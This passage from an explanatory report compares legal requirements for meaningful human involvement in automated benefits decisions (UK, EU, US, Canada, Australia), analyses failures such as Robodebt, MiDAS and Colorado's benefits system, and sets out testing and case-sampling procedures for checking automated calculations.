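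UK courts do not have to follow SCHUFA, which the Court decided after Brexit. Article 22A has its own test. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act does not define "meaningful". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published as draft guidance on 31 March, fills the gap with five criteria. The person should:

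- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person has to be involved in every case, before the organisation applies the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what the person did.

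Several people who work on home help would fail this test. The policy officer who wrote the rule of 0.50 for each 1 earned does not count, since the ICO excludes people who only design or build the system. A clerk who types in earnings of 190 does not count either, because the software still makes the decision. A supervisor who reads every file but needs a manager's permission to change a result lacks the necessary authority.

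The assessor's role is harder to classify. She visits the applicant, carefully decides ten ratings and enters them. If the software then adds them up and sends a letter granting level 2, a regulator could treat her as someone who has only entered data, although she made most of the judgements in the case. The agency would be in a much stronger position if the software showed her the suggested level and let her change it before the letter went out. She would need to compare the level with what she saw in the applicant's home, because a quick click on "confirm" would not meet the last criterion. In a similar example that the ICO gives of adequate involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning.

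The draft criteria set no minimum time per case and no expected rate of changed decisions. This is sensible because the right numbers depend on the decision, but it makes the test difficult to audit. An officer with full authority and good training who reviews 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. On paper she may satisfy the first four criteria, but whether she satisfies the fifth depends on what she can take in during that time.

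The ICO does not seem to have published final guidance by mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to publish the final version in the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is due later and unlikely to take effect before 2027. Ministers can also change the test under Article 22D by making regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, which state that a certain kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. An agency that relies on the draft should therefore record how its process meets each criterion, so it can recheck the process when the rules change.

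A person who intervenes after the decision needs similar powers. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), this reviewer should have access to all the data the system used, consider any new evidence from the applicant and have authority to change the result. The organisation must act on a request for intervention within a month, or three if the case is complex. Spot checks do not satisfy this duty either, because the applicant did not ask for them.

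Article 14 of the AI Act sets different requirements because it concerns supervision. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone could meet all of these conditions by monitoring a dashboard of error rates, without opening our applicant's file.

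The SNAP requirement keeps certification with accountable public employees, but it does not specify how closely they must check what the software proposes. Martin and colleagues reported many faulty SNAP refusals from 2022, when the requirement was already law, so requiring a person before the decision does not ensure that the person gets it right.

### Which decisions the rules cover

Article 22 and its UK replacement apply only to significant decisions, but benefits decisions easily meet this condition. The ICO counts approving or refusing a benefit as a legal effect. It adds that the amount awarded can affect someone's ability to pay rent, so an assessment decision can be significant too. It also lists insurance among the areas where a decision may have a similarly significant effect. When a decision would significantly affect some people but not others, the ICO advises organisations to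 apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell the two groups apart.

It is harder to say whether a simple calculation is a "decision". According to the ICO's draft, a decision involves evaluating or analysing personal information, and software that only applies a rule already set by a human does not make one. The draft's example is a shop that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. On a literal reading, the home-help formula is also a rule set by humans, so working out the 180 would not be a decision and none of the safeguards would apply.

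That reading seems too narrow. The same draft lists "determining tax liabilities due" as a decision with legal effect, and tax is often calculated by applying fixed rates to declared income. Unlike the card rule, the home-help formula uses facts about a particular person to determine how much she has to live on. A literal reading would also remove the safeguards where systematic errors are most likely to go unnoticed, since an outdated threshold of 140 in the software is also a human-set rule. Until the final guidance settles the point, an agency should treat a calculated payment as a decision.

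The AI Act does not cover most calculated payments. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. But under the Act's recitals, software that only carries out rules written by people does not count as AI. Article 14 would therefore probably not have covered any of the automated decisions that the Swedish auditors counted. It would cover a machine-learning system that a home-help agency used to predict how much care each applicant needs.

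The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as benefits are not yet in force. The Society for Computers & Law notes that the EU adopted changes to the Act on 29 June 2026 that postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR is unaffected and already applies to software of any kind.

M-25-21 also covers only AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not an official makes the final decision. The memorandum binds federal agencies, but state agencies decide SNAP claims. The Canadian directive likewise leaves out most social assistance, which the provinces run. Within the federal government, though, it is broader than the memorandum, covering any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including ordinary rule-based software.

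Australia has no equivalent of Article 22, and the Act behind each benefit determines whether software may make the decision. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. The government accepted the recommendation, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. Designers should check whether legislation has followed.

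A narrower Australian duty does have a starting date. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain uses of automation in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program is substantially and directly related to a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or interests. This includes programs that are a key factor in a human's decision, so an agency cannot avoid disclosure by having an official sign the decision. But the duty does not require the agency to give people a person to talk to.

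### For and against the UK change

Supporters of Articles 22A to 22D can point to the cost of having officials examine routine cases. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, expects automation to bring faster and more consistent decisions. Some invented figures show why concentrating staff on objections is attractive. Suppose software makes 100,000 payment decisions and gets 2 percent of them wrong, which is 2,000 errors:

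| | Officials check every case first | Officials check only objections |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Time per case | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total staff time | 8,333 hours | 500 hours |
| Errors corrected | 1,000 (officials notice half) | 200 (one in ten of those affected objects) |
| Staff time per error corrected | 8.3 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Errors left | 1,000 | 1,800 |

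Checking objections takes less than a third of the staff time per error corrected, but it leaves 800 more people with the wrong payment. The agency could use some of the saved hours to test the rules and sample decisions. Articles 22A to 22D do not require this, but it might prevent more errors than either approach in the table.

The people who object are also unlikely to be typical of those who lost money. To object, a person has to read the letter, suspect a mistake and feel able to complain. People who apply for home help are often old, ill or disabled, and some of them will find this as hard as reporting a change in their circumstances. The impact assessment cites a survey in which 91 percent of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. This suggests that many people would not choose this arrangement for themselves, though it does not show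 that the decisions would be worse.

Supporters could reply that the old prohibition often failed to ensure that a person was really involved. The ICO studied more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, before the new articles took effect. According to Inside Privacy, many described their recruitment tools as decision support, although the evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful involvement. A prohibition gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. Under the new articles, an agency can admit that software decides and make its staff available to applicants. However, organisations still have an incentive to pretend that a person is involved, because those that claim meaningful involvement do not have to provide the Article 22C safeguards.

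For UK benefits, the change is also smaller than it looks. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 already let computers make social security decisions, and the old data protection rules allowed automation that the law authorised. Under those rules, too, the agency had to notify the person, who then had a month to ask for a reconsideration or a new decision. The rules change more for organisations without that legal authority, including some private insurers, when they use no health data.

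On balance, the UK approach suits a payment that the applicant can check from her letter, such as 180 based on earnings of 190. It suits a care level much less well, because she cannot tell how another assessor would have scored her, and the agency cannot make up for help she went without. The continued restriction on health data is therefore an important protection, though a law authorising automation on grounds of substantial public interest can remove it.

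### The rules compared

| Rule | When a person must act | What the person must be able to do | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; then usually on request | Carry out more than a token review; someone who draws strongly on a score does not take it outside the rule | Significant decisions by any software, including a score that settles the outcome |
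| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | On request after the decision; before it if the decision uses health or other special category data and no condition is met | Under the ICO's draft: understand the system, consider the relevant data and have authority to change the result | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement; the position of simple calculations is unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (for benefits, from 2 December 2027) | While the system is in use, as a supervisor | Understand, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system | High-risk AI, including AI that evaluates eligibility for public benefits; not software that only follows human-written rules |
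| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Before the decision at impact levels III and IV | Make the final decision | Federal administrative decisions that software makes or assists |
| US, M-25-21 | As a supervisor, and on appeal where appropriate | Operate and oversee the AI with suitable training | High-impact AI in federal agencies |
| US, SNAP | Before the decision | Determine eligibility as a merit-system employee | Certification of households for food assistance |
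| Australia | Depends on the Act behind each benefit | Depends on that Act | No general rule on human involvement; from 10 December 2026, disclosure of programs substantially and directly related to significant decisions |

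## Checking an automated calculation

Human approval adds little when the step is arithmetic, even where the law requires a person to approve every payment. An officer who repeats the calculation behind our applicant's 180 will agree with the software, but she has checked only the subtraction. She would still agree if the earnings of 190 belonged to somebody else or covered a fortnight instead of a week, or if parliament had raised the threshold last month.

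Testing the software also takes far less time than checking every payment. Two people writing and running test cases for one week would spend about 80 hours, while checking 20,000 payments a week for five minutes each would take about 1,667 hours every week.

American lawyers had a similar argument about hearings. In 1970 the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that officials must offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments. Soon afterwards, the Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that fair hearings would not make decisions accurate and that agencies also needed a system of quality assurance (The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2025). For a calculation, this means people should check the rule in the software, the data, and the assumptions that connect the two.

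### Four faults behind a correct sum

A calculation can be free of arithmetical mistakes and still give the wrong payment for four reasons:

- The software misstates the law, as when the home-help system still uses a threshold of 140.
- The data are wrong, as when the file contains another woman's wages.
- The agency draws an unsound inference from correct data, as when it divides a year's income by 52 and treats the result as what she earned last week.
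- The software applies a correct rule to a case that its writers did not foresee, as when a public holiday brings two weekly wages into the same week.

Wrong data often come from a bad match between databases. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes the Federal Parent Locator Service, which compares American databases to find parents who owe child support. It sometimes confused people with the same or similar names. One man and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince a California district attorney's office that a debt of $206,000 was not his. Testing the child support rules would not have revealed this mistake, because correct rules can still be applied to the wrong man. An official could have found it by comparing a second identifier, such as a date of birth, or by phoning the man before demanding money.

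### When the software misstates the law

In September 2004 Colorado launched a single system to decide claims for food stamps (now SNAP), welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. State programmers wrote the rules into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that ran them. By April 2007, according to Citron, the programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another refused pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Some errors favoured the applicant, and those were less likely to produce complaints. For example, the system gave food stamps to students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law required.

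The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent.

Caseworkers had reviewed and finalised these decisions. Citron blames automation bias and concludes that software whose results an official approves differs little in practice from software that decides alone. But she relies on general research about automation, not on observation of Colorado's caseworkers, and some of her evidence suggests another explanation. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system's errors, and caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the results they needed. Many caseworkers evidently knew that the rules were wrong but had no power to change them. Programmers took two years to correct the cancer rule, although newspapers had reported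 it.

Fictitious data can also cause new errors later. Suppose the home-help software still uses the old threshold of 140, and an officer enters earnings of 180 instead of 190 to get the correct payment of 180. When the agency corrects the threshold, the payment will rise to 185, which is 5 too much.

The consequences in Colorado lasted for years. The state repaid the federal Department of Agriculture $9.4 million in 2008 because of errors in food assistance, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). County workers could need 80 screens to process one moderately complex application and had to copy data between screens by hand, which gave them many chances to make more mistakes.

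A similar fault appeared across much of the United States in 2023, when states resumed normal Medicaid renewals after the pandemic. Federal rules require a state to try automatic renewal first, using information it already holds, such as wage records. The state may send a form only to people whose eligibility it cannot confirm this way. *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, explained that some states were applying this test to the household instead of to each person in it.

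If a mother and son have a household income of 200 percent of the federal poverty level, the son qualifies in a typical state, because the median limit for children is 255 percent. The limit for most adults is 133 percent or lower, so the state may need to ask his mother for more information. It should renew his coverage and send a form about hers. The faulty systems sent a form about both of them and, if she did not return it, cancelled coverage for both.

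CMS ordered states to test their renewal logic, pause the affected cancellations and restore people's cover from the date they lost it. A state that could not quickly identify the affected individuals had to reinstate whole households. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) reported that nearly 500,000 people would regain cover and that 30 states had found the fault (29 states and Washington, D.C., according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*). An official who checked the mother's income would have found nothing wrong with the arithmetic, because the fault was that the software assessed the household as a whole when the law requires each person to be assessed separately.

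### Robodebt and the use of averages

Robodebt began in 2015 as a plan to recover overpayments from Australians who had received social security. The Department of Human Services had people's yearly earnings from the tax office, but benefits depended on their earnings in each fortnight. The department therefore spread each person's yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

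Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and spends the remaining 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting zero earnings each time.

averaged income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 a fortnight

actual income while on benefit: 0 a fortnight

The software attributes A$13,000 to a period in which she earned nothing. The current JobSeeker rates, which differ from those of the Robodebt years, show what this can cost her. An income of A$1,000 reduces a fortnight's payment by A$499.40:

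0.50 × (256 − 150) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 256) = 53.00 + 446.40 = 499.40

Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of A$6,492.20, although she owes nothing.

The tax office's figure, the reduction rates and the division are all correct here. The mistake is to assume that somebody who earned A$26,000 in a year earned A$1,000 in each fortnight. In the earlier home-help example, averaging two weeks' wages helped the applicant because she was on benefit in both weeks. But Robodebt's averaging could assign wages earned in months when a person claimed nothing to months when she claimed benefit.

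Assuming steady earnings was also unrealistic for this group. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on Robodebt, explains on Austaxpolicy that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. The assumption is a particular problem for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

In the class action that followed, the government admitted that debts based on averaged tax data had no proper legal basis. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts these debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The whole scheme affected 600,000 people, including those whose debts did not rely on averaging. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, and The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total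 cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's finding that "removing the human element" had been a key factor in the harm. Requiring an official to approve each debt would not have been enough, because an official with only the tax figure would also have divided 26,000 by 26 and got 1,000. The official could have prevented the debt by establishing the facts, for instance by asking the employer for payslips or asking the woman when her job ended. The software could not respond to such information. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission described it as a system of business rules that could take only specific, defined actions on the data it received.

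The department also had warnings. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals had also ruled against averaging in individual cases. The government kept raising debts solely on the basis of averaging until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop.

Michigan made much the same inference and used it to accuse people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. In many cases the agency averaged wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives him $500 in every week, so he appears to have worked during those eight weeks and hidden his wages.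 The averaging alone creates this discrepancy, and even a real discrepancy could be an honest mistake.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and a state review of some of them found that the system was wrong 93 percent of the time (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). That rate applied to fully automated findings (Associated Press, 2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Quarterly averaging accounted for 72 percent of the reversals.

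The two rates do not show that staff halved the number of errors, since staff may have worked on different kinds of case. The reversals do show that the agency had accused people without adequate evidence of what they earned in the weeks in question, and that having staff somewhere in the process had not stopped it. They do not prove that the claimants were innocent, because the agency reversed averaged cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages. In a further 15 percent of reversals, the agency learned something new by contacting the claimant, which it could have done before it accused anyone.

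Averaging over shorter periods can cause the same problem. *The ghost of robodebt* (University of Sydney, 2025) discusses income apportionment, an older Australian practice in which the agency spread the total on a payslip evenly across the benefit fortnights it overlapped. The practice produced A$4.31 billion in unlawful debts, affecting almost three million people. After a court decision in 2025, the agency has to recalculate the debts by a method the court approved. The median debt is only A$330, which may help explain why the practice lasted so long. The debts are 19 years old on average, so the payslips that would establish the correct amounts may no longer exist.

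### Two paydays in one month

The British case of Danielle Johnson is different because the software followed the law. Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. Its monthly assessment periods start on the day of the month when the person first became entitled, and a computer counts the wages the person receives in each period. At the time of the case, the computer disregarded part of the wages of people with children, called the work allowance, and reduced their benefit by 63 percent of the rest.

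Johnson worked at a school and claimed on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her employer paid her £472 on the last working day of the month. If the month ended on a weekend, she received her wage a day or two early, in a period that already contained the previous month's wage. The next period then contained none. With the 2018 allowance of £192, the reductions over two months were:

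one wage in each period: 2 × 0.63 × (472 − 192) = 352.80

both wages in one period: 0.63 × (944 − 192) = 473.76

Johnson lost £120.96 each time because she could use only one of her two allowances. Someone with these dates had four periods without a wage in 2018 and so lost about £484 that year. Johnson told the court that she was losing about £500.

The monthly changes were also hard to live with. Another claimant in the case received £64 for one period and well over £1,000 for others, though her work and family had not changed. Claimants fell behind with the rent and used food banks. Two said they had tried unsuccessfully to get their employers to change the payday.

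In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the regulations required the department to count wages in the period when the person received them. The lower court had read the regulations more flexibly, but the appeal judges thought this would undermine a system Parliament meant to be automated. The claimants still won because the court held that refusing to make an exception for such a predictable problem was irrational, which claimants rarely manage to prove.

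The department had argued that a benefit for millions of people needs simple inputs. It said that changing the software would cost at least £7.35 million and that an officer would need 1.5 hours to correct one case by hand. The objection to manual correction is strong, because the court accepted that the problem might affect 85,000 claimants, and one correction for each would take 127,500 hours. But anyone can work out years in advance which months end on a weekend, so the court thought the software could recognise two similar wages and move one into the next period. Osborne explains in *UC and 'double payment' of wages* that, since 16 November 2020, new rules have allowed the department to divide a double payment between two periods where this gives a more accurate result.

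The court found no document showing that officials had told the minister about the problem when they designed the system. A witness for the department said wages could not move between periods in common cases like these if employers reported the contracted payday rather than the day they actually paid. The tax authority's guidance asked employers to do this, but Johnson's employer and the others had apparently not followed it. A test with real payroll records would have shown the department that it could not rely on employers to follow the guidance.

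### A procedure for checking the calculation

Before anyone writes code, a lawyer and a policy officer should check each business rule against the Act, paying most attention to the exceptions, and sign it off. At the time of Citron's article, American law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. She warns that a programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

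The lawyer should also sign off on the inferences drawn from the data. For each data source, the agency writes down what the source records, what the agency infers from it, and what must be true for that inference to hold. The entry for Robodebt would have been "yearly income shows fortnightly income if the person earned the same amount every fortnight". A lawyer would find that hard to sign, because people often claim benefits when they have lost their work, so their income changes during the year. Publishing the rules can help outsiders find what the agency missed, and the royal commission recommended making business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny.

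For an independent recalculation, someone who has not seen the code works out complete cases from the Act and the original documents. The documents are essential because repeating Robodebt's calculation from the tax figure would have confirmed a debt that the payslips would have disproved. The department could have taken old cases for which it already had payslips and compared the real fortnightly earnings with the averages. The second calculation must also be independent of the first. Checking the 30 Medicaid programmes' renewals against one another would not have revealed the error they shared.

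Next, the agency writes test cases and works out the correct answers before it runs the software. Suppose home-help policy says that earnings count in the week when the applicant did the work. Some useful cases would be:

| Test case | Correct result | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 100 a week | 200 | None of the faults below; the software would pass |
| Earns 150 a week | 200 | Old threshold of 140, which gives 195 |
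| Earns 600 a week | 0 | No minimum in the formula, which gives −25 |
| Has a needs score of exactly 20 | Level 3 | "More than 20" coded instead of "20 or more", which gives level 2 |
| Earns 190 in each of two weeks, but receives both wages in the first | 180 + 180 = 360 | Counting by payday, which gives 85 + 200 = 285 |
| Earned 1,000 a week for 26 weeks, then claims for 26 weeks with no earnings | 200 in each week of the claim | Averaging over the year, which gives 25 |

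Ordinary test cases are the least informative. A tester who tried only applicants with low earnings would never discover the old threshold. Cases at a threshold reveal mistakes in a number or in a phrase such as "more than". Cases involving unusual circumstances are harder to think of, so the agency should ask front-line staff and advice charities for examples, and look through old complaints and appeals. If the lawyer and the policy officer cannot agree on the correct answer to a test case, they have found a gap in the rule.

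Testers cannot try every combination of circumstances. Ten circumstances, each present or absent, produce 1,024 combinations. Testers can start with six well-chosen cases, which are enough to cover every combination of any two circumstances. But Johnson's problem required three things at once: a claim at the end of the month, a payday at the end of the month, and a month that ended on a weekend or holiday. Tests that covered only pairs could easily have missed it. For important amounts, the agency should also run a full year of real dates and payroll records through the software.

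Before the new system takes over, the agency should run it alongside the old one on the same cases and explain every difference. If 400 of 10,000 payments differ and a change in the law accounts for 380, people need to examine the other 20. Comparing the results does not show which system is right and cannot detect a fault they share. The parallel run must also be long enough to include month-ends, holidays and the yearly change in rates. Colorado tried its system in a few counties for 20 days, less than one month's cycle of payments, and the contractor had not tested it for mistakes in the policy.

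Once the system is live, limits can stop a batch before it goes out. If 2 percent of recipients normally lose their payment in a week, the software could hold any batch in which more than 4 percent do, until a named official has found out why. Limits can also apply to one person, so that the software holds a decision that would halve her benefit when she has reported no change. In 2012, British officials told the minister that they were working on similar thresholds for Universal Credit, which would prompt an investigation of large changes in income, but the final system did not include them.

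A limit will not catch a small, steady error, such as an underpayment of 5 a week. Stopping a batch can also leave people without money, so the agency should decide in advance what it will pay during the delay. For home help, it could keep paying last week's amount and hold back only the reductions and cancellations.

Finally, the agency should rerun all its test cases after every change, even one that seems unrelated. This is especially important for the systems described by Digital Government Hub that combine several American benefits in one application, because a correction for food assistance could affect Medicaid. The agency should also add a test case for each new fault. When the law changes, it should update the correct answers, because outdated software will otherwise still pass the old tests. The Australian agencies that unlawfully cancelled income support after the 2022 amendment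 needed a test of the new requirement.

Retesting takes time and money, so the agency should include it in the contract with its supplier. Colorado has spent $30 million to $50 million a year since 2018 on the company that maintains its benefits system, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). A state that spends this much should specify who writes the test cases and not leave them all to the company whose work is being tested.

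The real failures would have called for different checks:

| Failure | Fault | Check most likely to catch it | Check likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado benefits | Misstated law | Legal sign-off of the rules, then test cases for each exception | A caseworker's approval of each result |
| Medicaid renewals | Misstated law | A test household in which only the child qualifies | Comparison with another state that has the same fault |
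| Child support debt | Wrong data | Comparison of a second identifier, or a call to the man | Tests of the child support rules |
| Robodebt | Unsound inference | Legal sign-off of the assumption, and recalculation from payslips | Recalculation from the tax figure |
| MiDAS | Unsound inference | Recalculation from weekly wage records | Tests of the arithmetic |
| Universal Credit | Correct rule, unforeseen case | Tests with real calendars and payroll records, and a limit on sudden changes | Comparison of the code with the regulations |

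These checks would have worked only if somebody with power over the system had acted on the results. Colorado's officials knew about many of their system's faults, and Robodebt continued for three years after the public criticism.

### Rules that a language model writes

A language model can draft code from the text of a benefit law, which may save programmers a great deal of time. The draft can contain the same mistakes as code written by programmers, such as a missing exception, and the agency can check for them with the same procedure. People should work out the correct answers to the test cases from the law. If one model writes both the code and the answers, the same misreading of the law may appear in both, and the software will pass the tests despite the error.

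Some agencies may go further and let AI apply the rules. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that understaffed American state agencies are experimenting with AI in benefits administration, and that one agency claimed its system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. An agency should test such a claim before relying on it, starting with the exceptions and thresholds where Colorado's programmers made mistakes.

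Passing the tests would still be weaker evidence for a model that reads each claim afresh than for ordinary code. If a model drafts a rule and people approve it, the resulting code will treat 190 the same way every time. A model that reads each claim may respond to the wording of a letter as well as the facts in it, and can give different answers to the same claim. The agency would need to repeat each test several times with the facts worded differently, and rerun all the tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

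## Choosing which cases a person examines before the decision

Test cases cannot reveal a mistake in one applicant's file, such as wages her employer misreported. Unless the law requires a person to consider every case before the decision, the agency has to choose which files its staff will examine.

Officials could examine every case, the cases that a risk system flags, a random sample, or every case the software proposes to refuse. To compare these options, suppose the software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 3,000 of them wrong. An official takes five minutes to review a file and, for simplicity, catches every error in it, though real reviewers miss some.

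### The same 100,000 cases, chosen four ways

Examining every file takes 8,333 hours and puts all 3,000 errors in front of a reviewer. Reviewers spend most of that time confirming correct results, because 97 of every 100 files have no errors.

At an error rate of about 3 percent, a random sample of 5,000 decisions should contain about 150 errors, and reviewing it takes 417 hours. The 2,850 people outside the sample whose decisions are wrong keep the wrong result, so the sample is mainly useful for estimating how common errors are. The number found will usually be between about 125 and 175, so the agency can conclude that roughly 2.5 to 3.5 percent of all its decisions are wrong. This estimate includes kinds of error that nobody thought to look for.

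A risk system scores each case on features associated with past errors, such as a recent change of job, and flags the highest-scoring cases. Suppose it flags 5,000 cases and 1,200 of them are wrong. In the same 417 hours, the cases officials review include eight times as many errors as the random sample did. The 95,000 unflagged cases still contain 1,800 errors.

The agency won't learn about those 1,800 from the flagged cases. Its officials will report that about one flagged file in four was wrong, which sounds impressive, and they would report the same if the unflagged files contained 18,000 errors. To find out, the agency has to draw a random sample from the cases the system passed:

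expected errors in 500 unflagged cases = 500 × 1,800 ÷ 95,000 = about 9

Finding nine errors in a sample of 500 gives only a rough estimate, because the unflagged cases could plausibly contain anywhere from about 800 to 3,200 errors. A sample of 5,000 would narrow the range to about 1,450 to 2,150, but would double the officials' work. The smaller sample is still worth reviewing because it would reveal if the system was missing most of the errors.

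The last method sends every proposed refusal to an official. Suppose the software proposes 20,000 refusals and 1,400 of them are wrong. Examining all 20,000 takes 1,667 hours and protects everyone who would have been wrongly refused. It misses the other 1,600 errors, which are all among the approvals. Some of those applicants will receive too much and others too little. The underpaid are easy to overlook because they are recorded as approved, as was the home-help applicant who got 130 instead of 180 because of a typing mistake. An agency that wants this method to protect people from losses has to treat a reduced payment or a lower care level as a refusal too.

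| Cases examined | Number | Staff time | Errors among them | Errors left | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 8,333 hours | 3,000 | 0 | Errors that the file does not show |
| Random sample | 5,000 | 417 hours | 150 | 2,850 | Most individual errors, and rare faults |
| Flagged cases | 5,000 | 417 hours | 1,200 | 1,800 | Errors unlike those found in the past |
| Proposed refusals | 20,000 | 1,667 hours | 1,400 | 1,600 | Wrong approvals, including payments that are too low |

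### When a sample comes back clean

Even a sample of 500, five times as large as the one in the Swedish example, can miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault affects 0.2 percent of cases, or 200 people out of 100,000:

chance that 500 cases include at least one = 1 − 0.998^500 = 63 percent

A sample of 500 cases will include no affected files more than a third of the time. Increasing the sample to about 1,500 would raise the chance of including at least one to 95 percent. The official also has to recognise the fault when she sees it. If she notices it in only half of the affected files, the chance that a sample of 500 reveals it falls to 39 percent, and if she finds only one such file, she may still take it for an isolated mistake.

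Managers should be careful when a review finds no errors. An agency that finds none in 500 files can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.6 percent of its decisions are wrong, but if it decides 100,000 cases, up to about 600 people could still have received a wrong decision.

Extra samples from groups with unusual circumstances help. Suppose all 200 affected applicants are among the 1,000 who have two employers. One in five of that group is affected, so a random sample of just 20 of its files has about a 99 percent chance of including at least one affected applicant. But somebody must first suspect that having two employers matters, and once the suspicion is that specific, a test case will usually settle it faster than any sample.

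### How German tax offices combine the methods

Germany requires its tax authorities to use several of these methods together. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, available in English in the German Federal Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal Code of Germany*, lets them use a risk management system to decide which cases need further investigation. The system has to meet four minimum conditions:

- It must send a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases to officials for a full examination.
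- Officials must examine the cases that it flags.
- Officials must also be able to pick out cases themselves.
- The authority must regularly review whether the system is achieving its aims.

Each condition makes up for a weakness in the others. The flags direct officials to the cases most likely to be wrong, and the random cases show what the flags miss. An official may have information the system lacks, for example that a local employer has been issuing faulty wage statements, and the third condition lets her act on it. At the regular review, the authority can change the system if the random cases have revealed a problem.

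The section does not define "sufficient", so an authority could satisfy its wording with a sample too small to reveal much. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because the technical details of these systems are secret, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the German procedure. Secrecy makes the system harder to exploit, since a taxpayer who knew that it ignored expenses below a certain amount could claim just under that amount. But it also means that only the authority can judge whether its selection is fair.

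According to the chapter, the system aims to detect risky cases to prevent tax evasion, which means looking for people who pay too little. Section 85 of the same code, as reprinted by LawEuro in *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence* (2021), is broader because it requires the authorities to ensure both that taxes are not understated and that they are not levied unjustly. A benefits agency that copies the German model should flag possible errors in both directions. For home help, it could flag applicants whose reported earnings fell sharply but whose payment didn't change, because they may be owed money.

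Based on the figures above, examining 5,000 flagged cases, 500 randomly selected unflagged cases and 300 chosen by officials would take 483 hours, less than 6 percent of the time needed to examine every case.

### Software may approve, but only a person may refuse

Some governments choose cases by outcome. The software can approve applications, and a person decides whether to approve or refuse the rest. This is because a wrongful refusal leaves an applicant without help and makes her responsible for objecting, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the agency money. The design also saves staff time, because approvals are often the larger and simpler group. Some legal limits still apply, such as German restrictions on automating discretion, which also cover favourable decisions.

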